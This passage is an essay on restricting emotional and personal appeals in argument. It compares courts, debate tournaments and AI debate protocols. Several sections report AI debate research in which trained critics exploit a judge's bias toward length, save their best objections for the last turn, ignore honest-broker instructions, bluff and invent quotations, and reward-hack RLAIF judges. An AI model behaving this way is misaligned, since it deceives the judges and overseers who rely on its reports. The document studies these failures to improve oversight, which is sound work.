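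They may also underestimate the importance of incompetence, since carelessness can lead a scientist to a wrong answer as easily as corruption can. Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on someone's honesty or motives may damage trust more than attacks on their ability. The strength of the allegations could also explain some of the gap. In the questionnaire, official investigators had found the fabrication, while the charge of sloppiness was only the opinion of many of Martinez's colleagues.

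The experiment can't show whether people overreacted to the payments, because every unattacked claim came with a scientist's name. Discrediting Martinez should remove only the support he had added, but measuring that support would require ratings of the same claims with no source. Nobody answered the attacks in the experiment, whereas in a trial or debate Martinez's side could have pointed to a second study by someone the company had never paid.

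### Two copies of one model

When the two sides in an AI debate are copies of the same model, any general fact about the model's character applies equally to both. Suppose tests have shown that the model invents a quotation in one answer out of ten. The judge should trust both debaters less but has no reason to prefer either, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1. Banning attacks on the opponent's general character therefore removes no evidence that would help the judge choose between them. Nor does excluding "my opponent is lying", because either copy can say it without penalty and it adds nothing to the claim that the opponent's answer is wrong.

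Personal criticism can be relevant to the reliability of a quoted source. If one copy cites Martinez's study, the other should be free to mention the eight years of payments he received, because the study rests partly on his word about data the judge has never seen. A rule against all personal criticism would help whichever debater chose the worse source. But in the Barnes experiment, news of a payment did about as much damage as a missing control group, so a debater who can find nothing wrong with a good study might look for something embarrassing about its author. A narrower rule could require the critic to say which claim depends on the author's word, and let the other side reply with evidence that doesn't.

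If the debaters are different models, their records may differ, and a record of inventing quotations would be relevant to any quotation the judge can't check. American rule-makers face a related problem with AI-generated evidence because, as Furman notes, nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee has therefore drafted a rule that would require the side offering such evidence to show, usually through an expert, that the system's methods are reliable. As of May 2026 the committee was still revising the draft.

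Two identical copies can behave differently in a debate because one has to defend the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a copy misquotes a document in 30% of debates when its answer is wrong and in 10% when its answer is right. If only one copy misquotes, and the two copies' errors are independent, the judge should multiply the odds that the other copy is right by about 3.9, which is 0.3/0.1 for the misquotation times 0.9/0.7 for the accurate quotation. A rule that stopped the honest copy from pointing out the misquotation would deprive the judge of that evidence.

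## Scoring content and style: competitive debate

Courts and the House of Commons restrict personal attacks mainly by forbidding them, while debating tournaments forbid much less. A speaker may plead for pity or ridicule the other side's case, and the judges decide afterwards how much credit to give. Tournaments differ on whether good delivery should earn credit of its own or only help a good argument.

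### World Schools: separate marks for style

The World Schools Debating Championships is an annual contest between national teams of secondary school students. Two teams of three debate a motion, a statement that one side supports and the other opposes. Each speaker gives an eight-minute speech, and each team finishes with a four-minute reply.

Under the World Schools Debating Championships' *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), judges mark each main speech out of 100, with 40 marks for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy. Content is the argument "divorced from the speaking style", and style is how the speaker speaks. Strategy covers whether the speaker saw which issues mattered, gave them priority and organised the speech well. A speaker who identifies the crucial question but answers it weakly should therefore score well for strategy and badly for content.

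The marking rules don't mention emotional language or personal experience. A speaker who describes her own family's eviction could presumably earn style marks for telling the story well and content marks if it supports her argument. But speakers lose style marks for "unnecessary and inaccurate uncharitable rhetoric", such as using demeaning terms for the other team's arguments or claiming that the team gave no reasoning when it did. If a speaker does this to avoid answering an important claim, judges should also lower her strategy and content marks. Judges decide how much to take off. The penalty covers only inaccurate rhetoric, so a speaker can still say that her opponents gave no reasons if they gave none.

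A separate code of conduct covers insults about someone's race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Complaints officers investigate breaches, and a committee can suspend or expel a participant after a hearing.

Judges must also make allowance for different accents, and must treat debaters who speak English as a second language "as if they were native English speakers". The second instruction could mean either that judges shouldn't penalise these debaters for their English or that they shouldn't make allowances for it.

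### A worked scoresheet

The marks out of 40 are misleading because judges can use only a small part of the scale. They must give each main speech 24 to 32 for content, the same for style, and 12 to 16 for strategy, for a total of 60 to 80. The ranges for a reply are half as large. The National Speech & Debate Association's *World Schools Debate* (2016), a ballot for American school competitions, prints the same ranges beside each speaker's name.

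Over three speeches and a reply, a team can lead by at most 28 points in content and 28 in style, so style can cancel out any advantage in argument. A much smaller difference is enough to change a result. In this invented example, the proposition argues better in every speech, the opposition speaks better in every speech, and the teams are equal on strategy.

| | Content | Style | Strategy | Total |
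|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition, each main speech | 29 | 27 | 14 | 70 |
| Opposition, each main speech | 27 | 30 | 14 | 71 |
| Proposition, reply | 14.5 | 13.5 | 7 | 35 |
| Opposition, reply | 13.5 | 15 | 7 | 35.5 |
| **Proposition, whole debate** | 101.5 | 94.5 | 49 | 245 |
| **Opposition, whole debate** | 94.5 | 105 | 49 | 248.5 |

The proposition leads by 7 points on content but trails by 10.5 on style, so it loses by 3.5. *Norms in World Schools Debate*, a guide for American judges, requires the team with the higher total to win, without exception. At the world championships, at least three judges mark independently and the majority decides, so the opposition would need at least one more judge to agree.

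However, judges may not reach their decisions by adding up marks. Training slides from the World Schools Debating Championships tell them to make a holistic judgement about which team did best at persuading them "by reasoned argument". A judge who thinks the proposition won on that basis has to adjust the marks until the totals agree. The scoresheet then records a verdict the judge had already reached, and it doesn't show how much style counted.

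The World Schools Debating Championships' guidance on marks also ties style to content. Under this guidance, the style of a speech worth 77 to 79 should make the content more engaging. This aim is sensible, but a judge who follows it has trouble treating content and style separately.

### World Universities: no marks for style alone

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) uses the British Parliamentary format, in which four teams of two compete in the same debate and judges rank them from first to fourth. Its *Debating and Judging Manual*, in the version compiled for the 2015 championships, rejects separate marks for style. It holds that an argument persuades through the reasons for it and the clarity and force with which the speaker explains them, and that a beautifully spoken sentence earns nothing if it gives no reason to accept the argument. According to the *WUDC Debating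 & Judging Manual* page, organisers overhauled the text in 2021 and updated it again for the 2026 championships, so judges may now work from different wording.

Under the 2015 text, judges should give little credit to appeals "merely to emotion or authority", except where these have a rational influence on an argument. But the text also treats an emotional response that makes people care about an outcome as legitimate support for an argument. It compares two descriptions of the same policy, one predicting "a rise in subsistence level deprivation amongst lower decile groups" and the other predicting that some of the poorest and most neglected people will be pushed into life-threatening poverty. The manual presents the second as better because it conveys what the policy would do to people.

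The second description adds information as well as feeling. A reader of the first might not realise that anyone could die. A speaker could state that fact in flat language, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the feeling.

The manual says a strong accent is not bad style and should count against a speaker only if the judges can't understand the words despite their best efforts. Speakers also may not use props, so the advocate in the river dispute could describe the sick child but not hold up the photograph. The chair can interrupt a speaker who tries to use one.

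Judges may not deduct marks for an offensive remark just because they think it breaks the tournament's equity policy, its rules on respectful conduct. They can take the remark into account only if it makes the speech less persuasive or is unfair to other speakers. A separate equity team deals with the misconduct. Similarly, the House of Commons leaves accusations of lying for a separate debate, though a judge in British Parliamentary debating can still find a racist speaker unpersuasive when scoring the speech.

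### The ordinary intelligent voter

The World Universities manual asks judges to imagine how an "ordinary intelligent voter" would respond to weak appeals, rather than banning those appeals. This voter reads newspapers closely but has no specialist knowledge, holds no prior view on the motion, and doesn't fall for fallacies or deception. The manual concedes that few if any real people are like this.

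The imagined voter is meant to protect against stylistic appeals as well as emotional ones. A judge with an economics degree may understand a passing reference to the Laffer curve, a supposed relationship between tax rates and revenue. But the voter wouldn't, so unless the speaker explains the term, the judge should treat the reference as "making some clever sounding noises". Judges who recognise a speech as irrational rabble-rousing also may not reward it on the ground that an ordinary voter would have been taken in.

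This approach keeps whatever evidential weight an appeal has, since the judge hears everything. Its weakness, as with limiting instructions in court, is that a judge moved by a speech must set that feeling aside and estimate how far someone else would have been moved. Debate judges have one advantage over jurors in that they must explain their ranking to the teams after most preliminary rounds. Having to give reasons might make a judge notice that they had none, although people can also find respectable reasons for a decision they made on other grounds.

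A judge who brought no views to a debate would have to accept any claim that nobody answered. World Universities judges come fairly close to this, because they must give some credit to an argument that is neither rebutted nor wildly implausible. World Schools judges must mark down a weak argument even if the other team misses the weakness. The World Schools rule protects better against a misleading speaker with a poor opponent, but it also lets the judge's own opinions affect the result more.

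The imagined voter also varies between competitions. The Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge's Handbook* for the 2027 Ronald Reagan Debate Series, an American competition, asks judges to take the perspective of the average American voter and lets them penalise excessive jargon. The foundation's *Official Judge Handbook* for 2026 asks for "ideas, not attacks" and encourages speakers to use stories and real-world examples. A personal story that supports an argument would fit both competitions, but it may move an average voter more easily than a voter who is immune to sophistry.

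### Policy debate and its evidence cards

Policy debate, a format used in American schools and colleges, relies more heavily on published evidence. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a proposal by a former high school debater, describes a debate of about 90 minutes between two teams of two. Each speaker gives a constructive speech of eight or nine minutes to build a case, and later a rebuttal of five or six minutes. After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes and can expose a bad citation or a misleading claim. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in rebuttals.

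Debaters prepare evidence cards, which are extracts from articles, books or reports. A debater underlines the key points, highlights the words to read aloud, and writes a short summary called a tag. The card also includes a citation, so the other team can challenge the source.

These rules leave less room for charm than World Schools does, but they have encouraged a different stylistic tactic. Many debaters read at around 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. At that speed, an eight-minute speech contains about 2,400 words. An opponent who speaks at an ordinary pace can't answer every argument, so the faster team has an advantage even though both teams have the same time limit.

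### Whether judges follow the rules

In the Monash Debating Review (2013), Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 13 European university championships and one world championship. These tournaments use the British Parliamentary format, in which judges rank the teams and mark each speaker out of 100. On average, men scored 1.2 points more per round than women, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

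Part of the gap probably came from experience. Men had attended more previous championships, and each additional year of experience was associated with about 1.8 more points. Pierson estimated that this left much of the gap unexplained, though she acknowledged that her data might understate the effect of experience. Women scored 0.6 points higher than usual in debates on gender-related topics. They may have given better speeches on those topics, or judges may have found them more credible.

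Pierson tested each judge for gender bias by comparing their marks with those other judges gave the same speakers. After Pierson corrected for the number of tests, no individual judge showed a statistically significant bias. But 17% to 20% of judges showed a preference for one gender at a threshold that about 5% would cross by chance. Among 17 judges who worked at both 2013 championships, those who favoured one gender at the first tended to favour the same gender at the second.

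This suggests that gender affects some judges' marks, but not that judges generally favour men. In mixed teams, men scored only 0.2 points more than their female partners. The gap would probably have been bigger if judges had been heavily penalising women's delivery, unless judges tend to give partners similar marks. Among the very top speakers, women had outscored men at the latest world championship and the last three European ones. Pierson suggested a better test, in which the speech stays the same and only the speaker's gender changes.

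Separate marks would also let researchers check whether a gap between men's and women's scores lies in content or style, which they can't tell from a single mark. If the gap appeared in World Schools style marks but not in content marks, they would have some reason to suspect that judges were reacting to how women spoke.

Interviews in the same issue of the Monash Debating Review suggest why delivery might matter. Clara Spera, Niamh Ní Mhaoileoin and Muireann O'Dwyer spoke to four women and one man. All four women said they acted more confident in debates than they were elsewhere. One had tried to change how she spoke after several judges told her to "calm down", while another thought she had to be more aggressive to convince judges. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but these women were getting conflicting signals about good style.

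Gemma Buckley and Melanie Tedja surveyed 1,022 debaters about discrimination based on language, race, religion, ethnicity or nationality. A third of respondents, and 40% of those who spoke English as a second language, said they had experienced it. Buckley recalled judges at a 2009 championship who said they "couldn't understand anything" Tedja had said, although Tedja was then teaching undergraduates in English. The survey circulated on Facebook under a title that mentioned discrimination, so people who had experienced it may have been more likely to respond. Still, rules on accents should prevent what Buckley described, and a judge who makes too little effort to listen can sincerely believe he has followed them.

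### How AI debaters score

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama 3.1 405B compete against 20 experienced human debaters. They held 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side proposes a motion and the other opposes it. Each debate had six turns. Five people rated every debate without knowing who the debaters were. They chose a winner and gave separate scores from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

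The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. The model dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to how well current models debate.

The model won only slightly more than half the time, which is less than one might expect from a debater with equal substance and better presentation. The raters may have given presentation little weight when they chose a winner, or the model may have done worse on something that mattered more to them. These averages don't show which. On a World Schools scoresheet, the same advantage in presentation would have earned the model extra marks automatically.

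In *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025) studied prepared arguments rather than whole debates. They randomly selected 30 evidence cards by American college students, 16 for one side of a policy debate motion and 14 for the other. They gave a version of GPT-4 the same source texts and asked it to make its own cards. The researchers rated each card from low to high on Aristotle's three means of persuasion: ethos, pathos and logos. They also checked for features such as cause-and-effect reasoning or language that played up a threat.

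| Feature | Share of students' cards | Share of GPT's cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an expert | 70% | 67% |
| Plays up a threat | 37% | 40% |
| Appeals to empathy or shared morals | 20% | 17% |
| Relies on accepted facts | 20% | 47% |
| Explains cause and effect | 97% | 37% |

The students scored significantly higher on logos, while the differences in ethos and pathos were not significant. Over a third of the students' cards played up a threat, so even a format built on published evidence leaves debaters plenty of opportunity to appeal to fear. They can do this by choosing frightening passages, even if they read them in a monotone.

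The gap in reasoning may partly reflect length. On average, the students highlighted 67 words per card to read aloud, while GPT highlighted only 24, which leaves little space to explain why one event would cause another. The measure of emotion is also doubtful. As an example of strongly emotional content, Wu and colleagues give a passage arguing that soldiers make mistakes because of anger, fatigue or fear, while autonomous weapons feel none of these. The passage mentions emotions but is unlikely to arouse them. No judge heard the cards, so the study can't show which would have won a debate.

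### Winning and being right

Critics often object that competitive debate rewards persuasion over truth, and tournaments are partly designed to do so. The draw decides which side a university team must defend, often against its members' own beliefs, and the better team should win from either side. A win is therefore much better evidence that the team is skilled than that its side of the motion is right.

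A debate may still change what people believe. In the experiment by Belluzzo and colleagues, raters' own views tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether a human or the model had argued for it. Some may have chosen the winner because that side had already persuaded them. Either way, a skilled debater on the wrong side could leave an audience further from the truth.

One way to separate skill from truth is to repeat the debate with the teams' sides swapped. If the same team wins both times, the results mostly reflect its skill, but if the same side of the motion wins both times, that side probably had better arguments available, or at least ones that judges found easier to accept. Human teams would remember the first debate, but researchers can rerun an AI model without that memory. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, written by a former debater, recommends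 swapping sides, along with other features of policy debate, when AI models argue before a judge.

The proposal responds to an experiment in which one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. The critic learned to save its best objection for the last turn, when the other model could not reply. Policy debate deals with this by banning new arguments in rebuttals and giving the final speech to the side that must prove its case. The proposal concedes that many arguments in policy debate are ridiculous, but considers the rules worth studying because debaters have refined them over decades.

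Two other former debaters were sceptical. David Africa, who has won a major international tournament and judged its final, replied that human debate teaches more about how AI debate could fail than about how it could succeed. Debaters learn to speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it, and he had seen something similar in his own AI experiments. He also found that AI debaters agreed with each other too readily. Training them to be aggressive might fix that, but it could also make them aggressive in other settings.

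Ethan Elasky, who competed in a one-on-one American format and now researches AI debate, thought that the most competitive formats had degenerated. He said that almost the only fixed rules left are the two sides, the speech times and the motion, and that teams often don't even debate the motion. To stop debaters from saving arguments for the end, he suggested a narrower rule that would require them to make each argument in the first speech or in direct response to something new.

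The sceptics are more convincing on style. Policy debate's rules can stop debaters from hiding an argument until the last speech, but they didn't stop them from talking at 300 words a minute. The proposal's author similarly worries that if AI speeches are limited in length, models might compress their arguments into language that no human would use.

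## Limiting what AI debaters may say: word limits and checked claims

The former debaters who doubted that human tournaments were a good model for AI debate worried that AI models would pick up bad habits. Some researchers explicitly ask AI debaters to be persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told each debater to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and reminded it that winning was the main aim. Most of their questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to forbid a roommate who hopes for a music career from practising at home. The group gave debaters the same instruction in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used questions about science and technology.

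Researchers limit the length of AI debaters' speeches, fix who speaks when, and sometimes check that quotations are genuine. None of these rules targets emotional appeals, so a debater limited to 100 words may still use all of them to describe a dying child.

### Speaking order and quotations

When debaters take turns, the second one reads the opponent's latest speech before answering it and has the last word. To see whether this matters, Carro and colleagues ran their 2025 debates in two formats, with debaters either taking turns or writing simultaneously. Four models debated in all six possible pairings, with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker by more than chance could explain in five of the six pairings. In the 2026 debates, both sides therefore wrote simultaneously, and the researchers prepared each debate in both orders.

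People may lean the other way. In the detective debates run by Liu and colleagues, participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so some of the gap may be because two of the stories were easier than the others. Speaking order is not evidence for either side, and researchers can cancel its effect by swapping the speeches. The main drawback is that debaters who write at the same time must wait a round before they can answer each other.

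Quotation checks go back at least to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), in which models debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked whether each quotation matched the text. Judges were right more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

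A check like this catches invented quotations without excluding any real ones. But a debater can still quote a real passage out of context or choose a frightening one, as college debaters can when they prepare evidence cards. The program also needs a text to search, so it can't check a claim such as "breaking a promise would be cruel".

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues gave AI debaters reference sources to cite in arguments about COVID-19. People judged whether claims about the disease were true, and could question both debaters. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser also cited sources, so citations alone can't explain why debate did better.

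### Training a critic with a word limit

These experiments used finished models. Training models to win debates is a harder test, because training rewards whatever sways the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model practises a task and an AI judge's verdicts serve as its reward. AI judges sometimes give wrong answers higher marks because they are phrased persuasively. A model that trains for long enough can learn to exploit such errors, so that its marks rise while its work gets worse, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

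In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent would prevent reward hacking. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers could check the answers, but kept them out of the debate training.

In each debate, a generator solves a problem and shows its working. A critic responds to the solution, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, is trained to play both generator and critic. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. On its own, the judge solves about two thirds of the problems. The generator starts slightly below that level but soon passes it, so the judge has to assess a stronger model's work.

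The researchers ran the judge eight times on each debate. The generator's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts went to the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The critic therefore earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right.

In early experiments the critic had no word limit, and its critiques grew much longer. The judge was biased towards length, so the critic soon won on almost every problem. Longer critiques were a stylistic appeal that worked whether or not the solution was sound. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy collapsed, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

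The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words in separate training runs. They stated the limit in the critic's instructions and enforced it by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the number of excess words. The limit applied only to what the critic showed the judge. The critic's private reasoning and the generator's solution had no word limit.

With these limits, the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% on problems it had not trained on. A generator trained on a judge's verdicts without a critic peaked at 72.6%, and one rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the two.

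The critic raised peak accuracy by only two percentage points, but it also kept accuracy near that peak as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. Keeping accuracy stable is valuable on questions with no answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

### What the word limit costs

None of these three figures compares a limited critic with an unlimited one. The 74.7% pools four debate runs, and the 72.6% pools three runs with no critic. The evidence for the word limit comes from the preliminary experiments in which the unlimited critic dominated the debate. The exact limit seems to have mattered less, since accuracy was similar at 50, 100 and 150 words. But at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

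Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also cuts useful explanation. A critic can say in a dozen words that the fourth line of a solution divides by zero, but might need 200 to show that a proof counts some cases twice. Under a 100-word limit, the judge would get the first objection in full but might not understand the second, and the generator could learn that the judge won't penalize double counting. The limit still passes the test for exclusion in this setting, because a judge that almost always sides with a long critique would do better with a shorter one.

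Explaining the truth to this judge was hard in any case. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too erratic, for the critic to learn much from them.

In an experiment without a critic, the researchers required the generator to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a maximum length. Its accuracy peaked lower than it did without this rule, and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

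Word limits may also do little against emotional appeals, which can be very short. In the dispute about the river, the advocate against the factory could say in ten words, "That child may never walk again because of this factory." The factory's advocate would need many more words to explain why the river could not have caused the illness, and might run out if both had the same limit. A limit designed to stop padding could therefore help an advocate who relies on pity, though experiments on mathematics problems can't show whether it does.

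### Instructions and rewards

The DeepMind experiments also suggest that a ban on emotional appeals would fail if it were only an instruction. The critic's usual instructions were to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that matter. In another version, its instructions were to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

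The reward also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first. During training it learned to ignore those instructions, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

If pity wins debates and the reward depends only on winning, training will probably teach a model to use pity whatever its instructions say. A ban would need a penalty, like the one for extra words. A program can count words, but someone has to decide whether a sentence about a dying child is an emotional appeal or a relevant fact. If another AI model made that decision, the debaters could learn to fool it too.

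Instructing the judge also has limits. In the DeepMind study, the judge's instructions always included the words "Ignore persuasive language", yet the generator trained without a critic still learned to mislead the judge. Courts have had similar trouble getting jurors to disregard what they have heard.

A judge can't discount a tactic without noticing it. Only 30% of the participants whom Liu and colleagues asked could identify which side had used a manipulative technique. Those who identified it chose the manipulative side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may just have been more willing to find fault with its style.

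A court or researcher can let the other side answer instead of silencing a debater. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a judge they had deliberately weakened by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic relied on bluffs and routinely invented quotations. When the generator could reply, the judge stayed more accurate and the generator's solutions improved. The replies were hardly restrained, with capital letters and accusations against the critic. Checking quotations could have caught the invented ones without any reply.

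Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some bad conduct from the critic because they keep only the generator's first answer after training. The critic may even lie, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers. The researchers were still discouraged by the critic's use of capital letters and its demands on the judge. A court can tolerate less, because the verdict itself decides whether someone goes to prison.

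### Treating a criticism as a claim to check

How much a debater's style matters depends partly on whether the judge checks the debater's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined how AI judges use a critic's statements. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they also used a format in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

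They reviewed the judges' explanations to see whether each judge had worked through the answer or only summarized what the debaters said. The table shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking. Each range covers a short and a full version of the format. The last column shows how many points a critic added to the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights performance on right and wrong answers equally.

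| Debater and judge | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | −0.2 |

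The first three judges improved, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The changes for the last two were not statistically significant. The first result depends partly on the judge's instructions, since the gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified them.

In the last two pairs, the judges did less checking once a critic appeared. They summarized its statements as testimony when they could have verified them. By Walton's test, a judge that can check a criticism, such as a claim that line four divides by zero, doesn't have to trust the critic, so the critic's tone shouldn't matter.

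However, it isn't clear that checking caused the benefit. In the same two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could do little to help the judge. Elasky and colleagues think that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that checks. But in each of their five pairs, both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

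Checking claims is also easier in programming, where a judge can try a counterexample, than in ethics, where a judge must still weigh the facts after checking them.

Debate can make human judges more accurate even when the debaters are instructed to use rhetoric. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. In the ordinary debate condition, people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy made three speeches of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

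The improvement started from a low base. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant drop. All the debaters had the same word limit and instruction to use rhetoric, so the study can't show whether either one helped or hurt.

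### Whether emotion is the main lever

A ban on emotional appeals is worth its drawbacks only if those appeals account for much of an argument's persuasive effect. The largest body of evidence comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, such as to supply plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing. The simplest instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy specified.

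Instructing chatbots to supply information worked best, and was about 27% more persuasive than the simplest instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simplest instruction. If AI debate works the same way, a ban on appeals to pity and fear would not restrict the debaters' most persuasive method. It would not keep their claims accurate either, because the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So on factual questions, researchers would probably do better to check claims than to restrict tone.

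The comparison is indirect, however. None of the eight instructions was to arouse fear, pity or anger. Stories often stir feelings, but so do facts, such as the number of children in hospital after a flood. The chatbots also had no opponent. In a debate, the other side can expose a false statistic but can't easily refute a feeling, so emotional appeals may survive debate better than bad evidence does. And some moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to a friend, leave debaters few facts to supply.

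### No direct test of a ban

No published experiment appears to have compared verdicts from AI debates where emotional appeals are forbidden with verdicts from unrestricted debates, on moral questions or any other kind.

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues comes closest, because it used 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and speeches of about 200 words. But the researchers instructed every debater to use rhetoric, so they had no restricted group for comparison. They also could not measure accuracy, because the questions had no agreed answers.

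Carro and colleagues found that the judge tended to give the same verdict on a question in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that rhetoric had limited power over it. They think the judge's prior views played a large part. Another possibility is that one side had better arguments in many of the dilemmas. The judge was an AI model, and a person might respond more strongly to a story about suffering.

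Researchers could start with factual questions that people have strong feelings about, such as the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used. One group of judges would read debates by models trained with a penalty for emotional appeals, another would read debates by models trained without one, and the researchers would compare how often each group was right. If the penalty raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, they would need about 560 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. In total, that is about three times the size of the study by Liu and colleagues.

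For moral questions, researchers could use dilemmas with an answer that nearly everyone accepts and test whether that answer wins more often when emotional appeals are banned. If it does, that would be evidence that the appeals were misleading judges in easy cases. Researchers would learn less about hard cases, where people may disagree because some feel something that others do not.

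## Rewriting arguments in neutral language before they are judged

Enforcing a ban on emotional appeals requires deciding which sentences break it. Neutral rewriting avoids that decision because every speech from both sides is rewritten, whether or not it contains an appeal. Advocates can still write emotionally, but the judge reads only the rewritten versions.

### The procedure

The process takes four steps:

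1. The advocate writes a speech in any tone.
2. A separate model restates the speech in plain words. It follows the same instructions for both sides, and nobody tells it which side they favour.
3. A checker compares the two versions claim by claim, and sends the restatement back if a claim has disappeared, changed or crept in. The checker could be a person, another model or the advocate.
4. The judge reads only the restatements and decides.

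In a debate with several turns, the opponent should answer the restatement too. Otherwise the judge will read replies to phrases they haven't seen.

The two sides at least agree on the wording of a stipulation, such as the one Old Chief offered. When a third party rewrites the arguments in neutral language, that person chooses the wording, and a careless rewriter can weaken an argument that the opponent could not have answered.

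### One argument, rewritten twice

Suppose two advocates disagree about what the staff of a care home should tell Margaret, a resident with dementia whose husband has died. One of them writes:

> Every morning Margaret asks where her husband is, and every morning the staff tell her he is dead. She hears it as news each time, and she sobs until lunch. It is cruel. Anyone with a heart would say he is at work.

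A careless rewriter might produce this:

> A resident with dementia regularly asks about her late husband. Staff tell her that he has died, which distresses her. This is not advisable. Staff could say that he is at work.

| Original | Restatement | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Every morning" | "regularly" | How often it happens |
| "She hears it as news each time" | (nothing) | That she loses her husband again every day |
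| "sobs until lunch" | "causes distress" | How badly she suffers, and for how long |
| "It is cruel" | "not advisable" | The claim that the staff are doing wrong |
| "Anyone with a heart" | (nothing) | An insult to people who disagree |

Only the insult deserved to go, because it has no evidential weight. The other changes remove facts or claims that the judge needs. A more careful rewriter could keep nearly all of them:

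> A resident with dementia asks every morning where her husband is. Staff tell her he has died. She does not remember hearing this before, and she cries until lunch. Staff do not have a good enough reason to cause this suffering, so they should say he is at work.

This version is still sad to read because of the facts it reports, so a rewriter could not remove the sadness without removing those facts.

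Words such as "cruel", "betrayal" and "cowardly" are hard to put into neutral language because they describe and evaluate at once. To call an act cruel is to say, roughly, that it causes suffering out of indifference or for pleasure, and also to condemn it. Philosophers call such words thick terms. A thin term such as "wrong" condemns an act but barely describes it.

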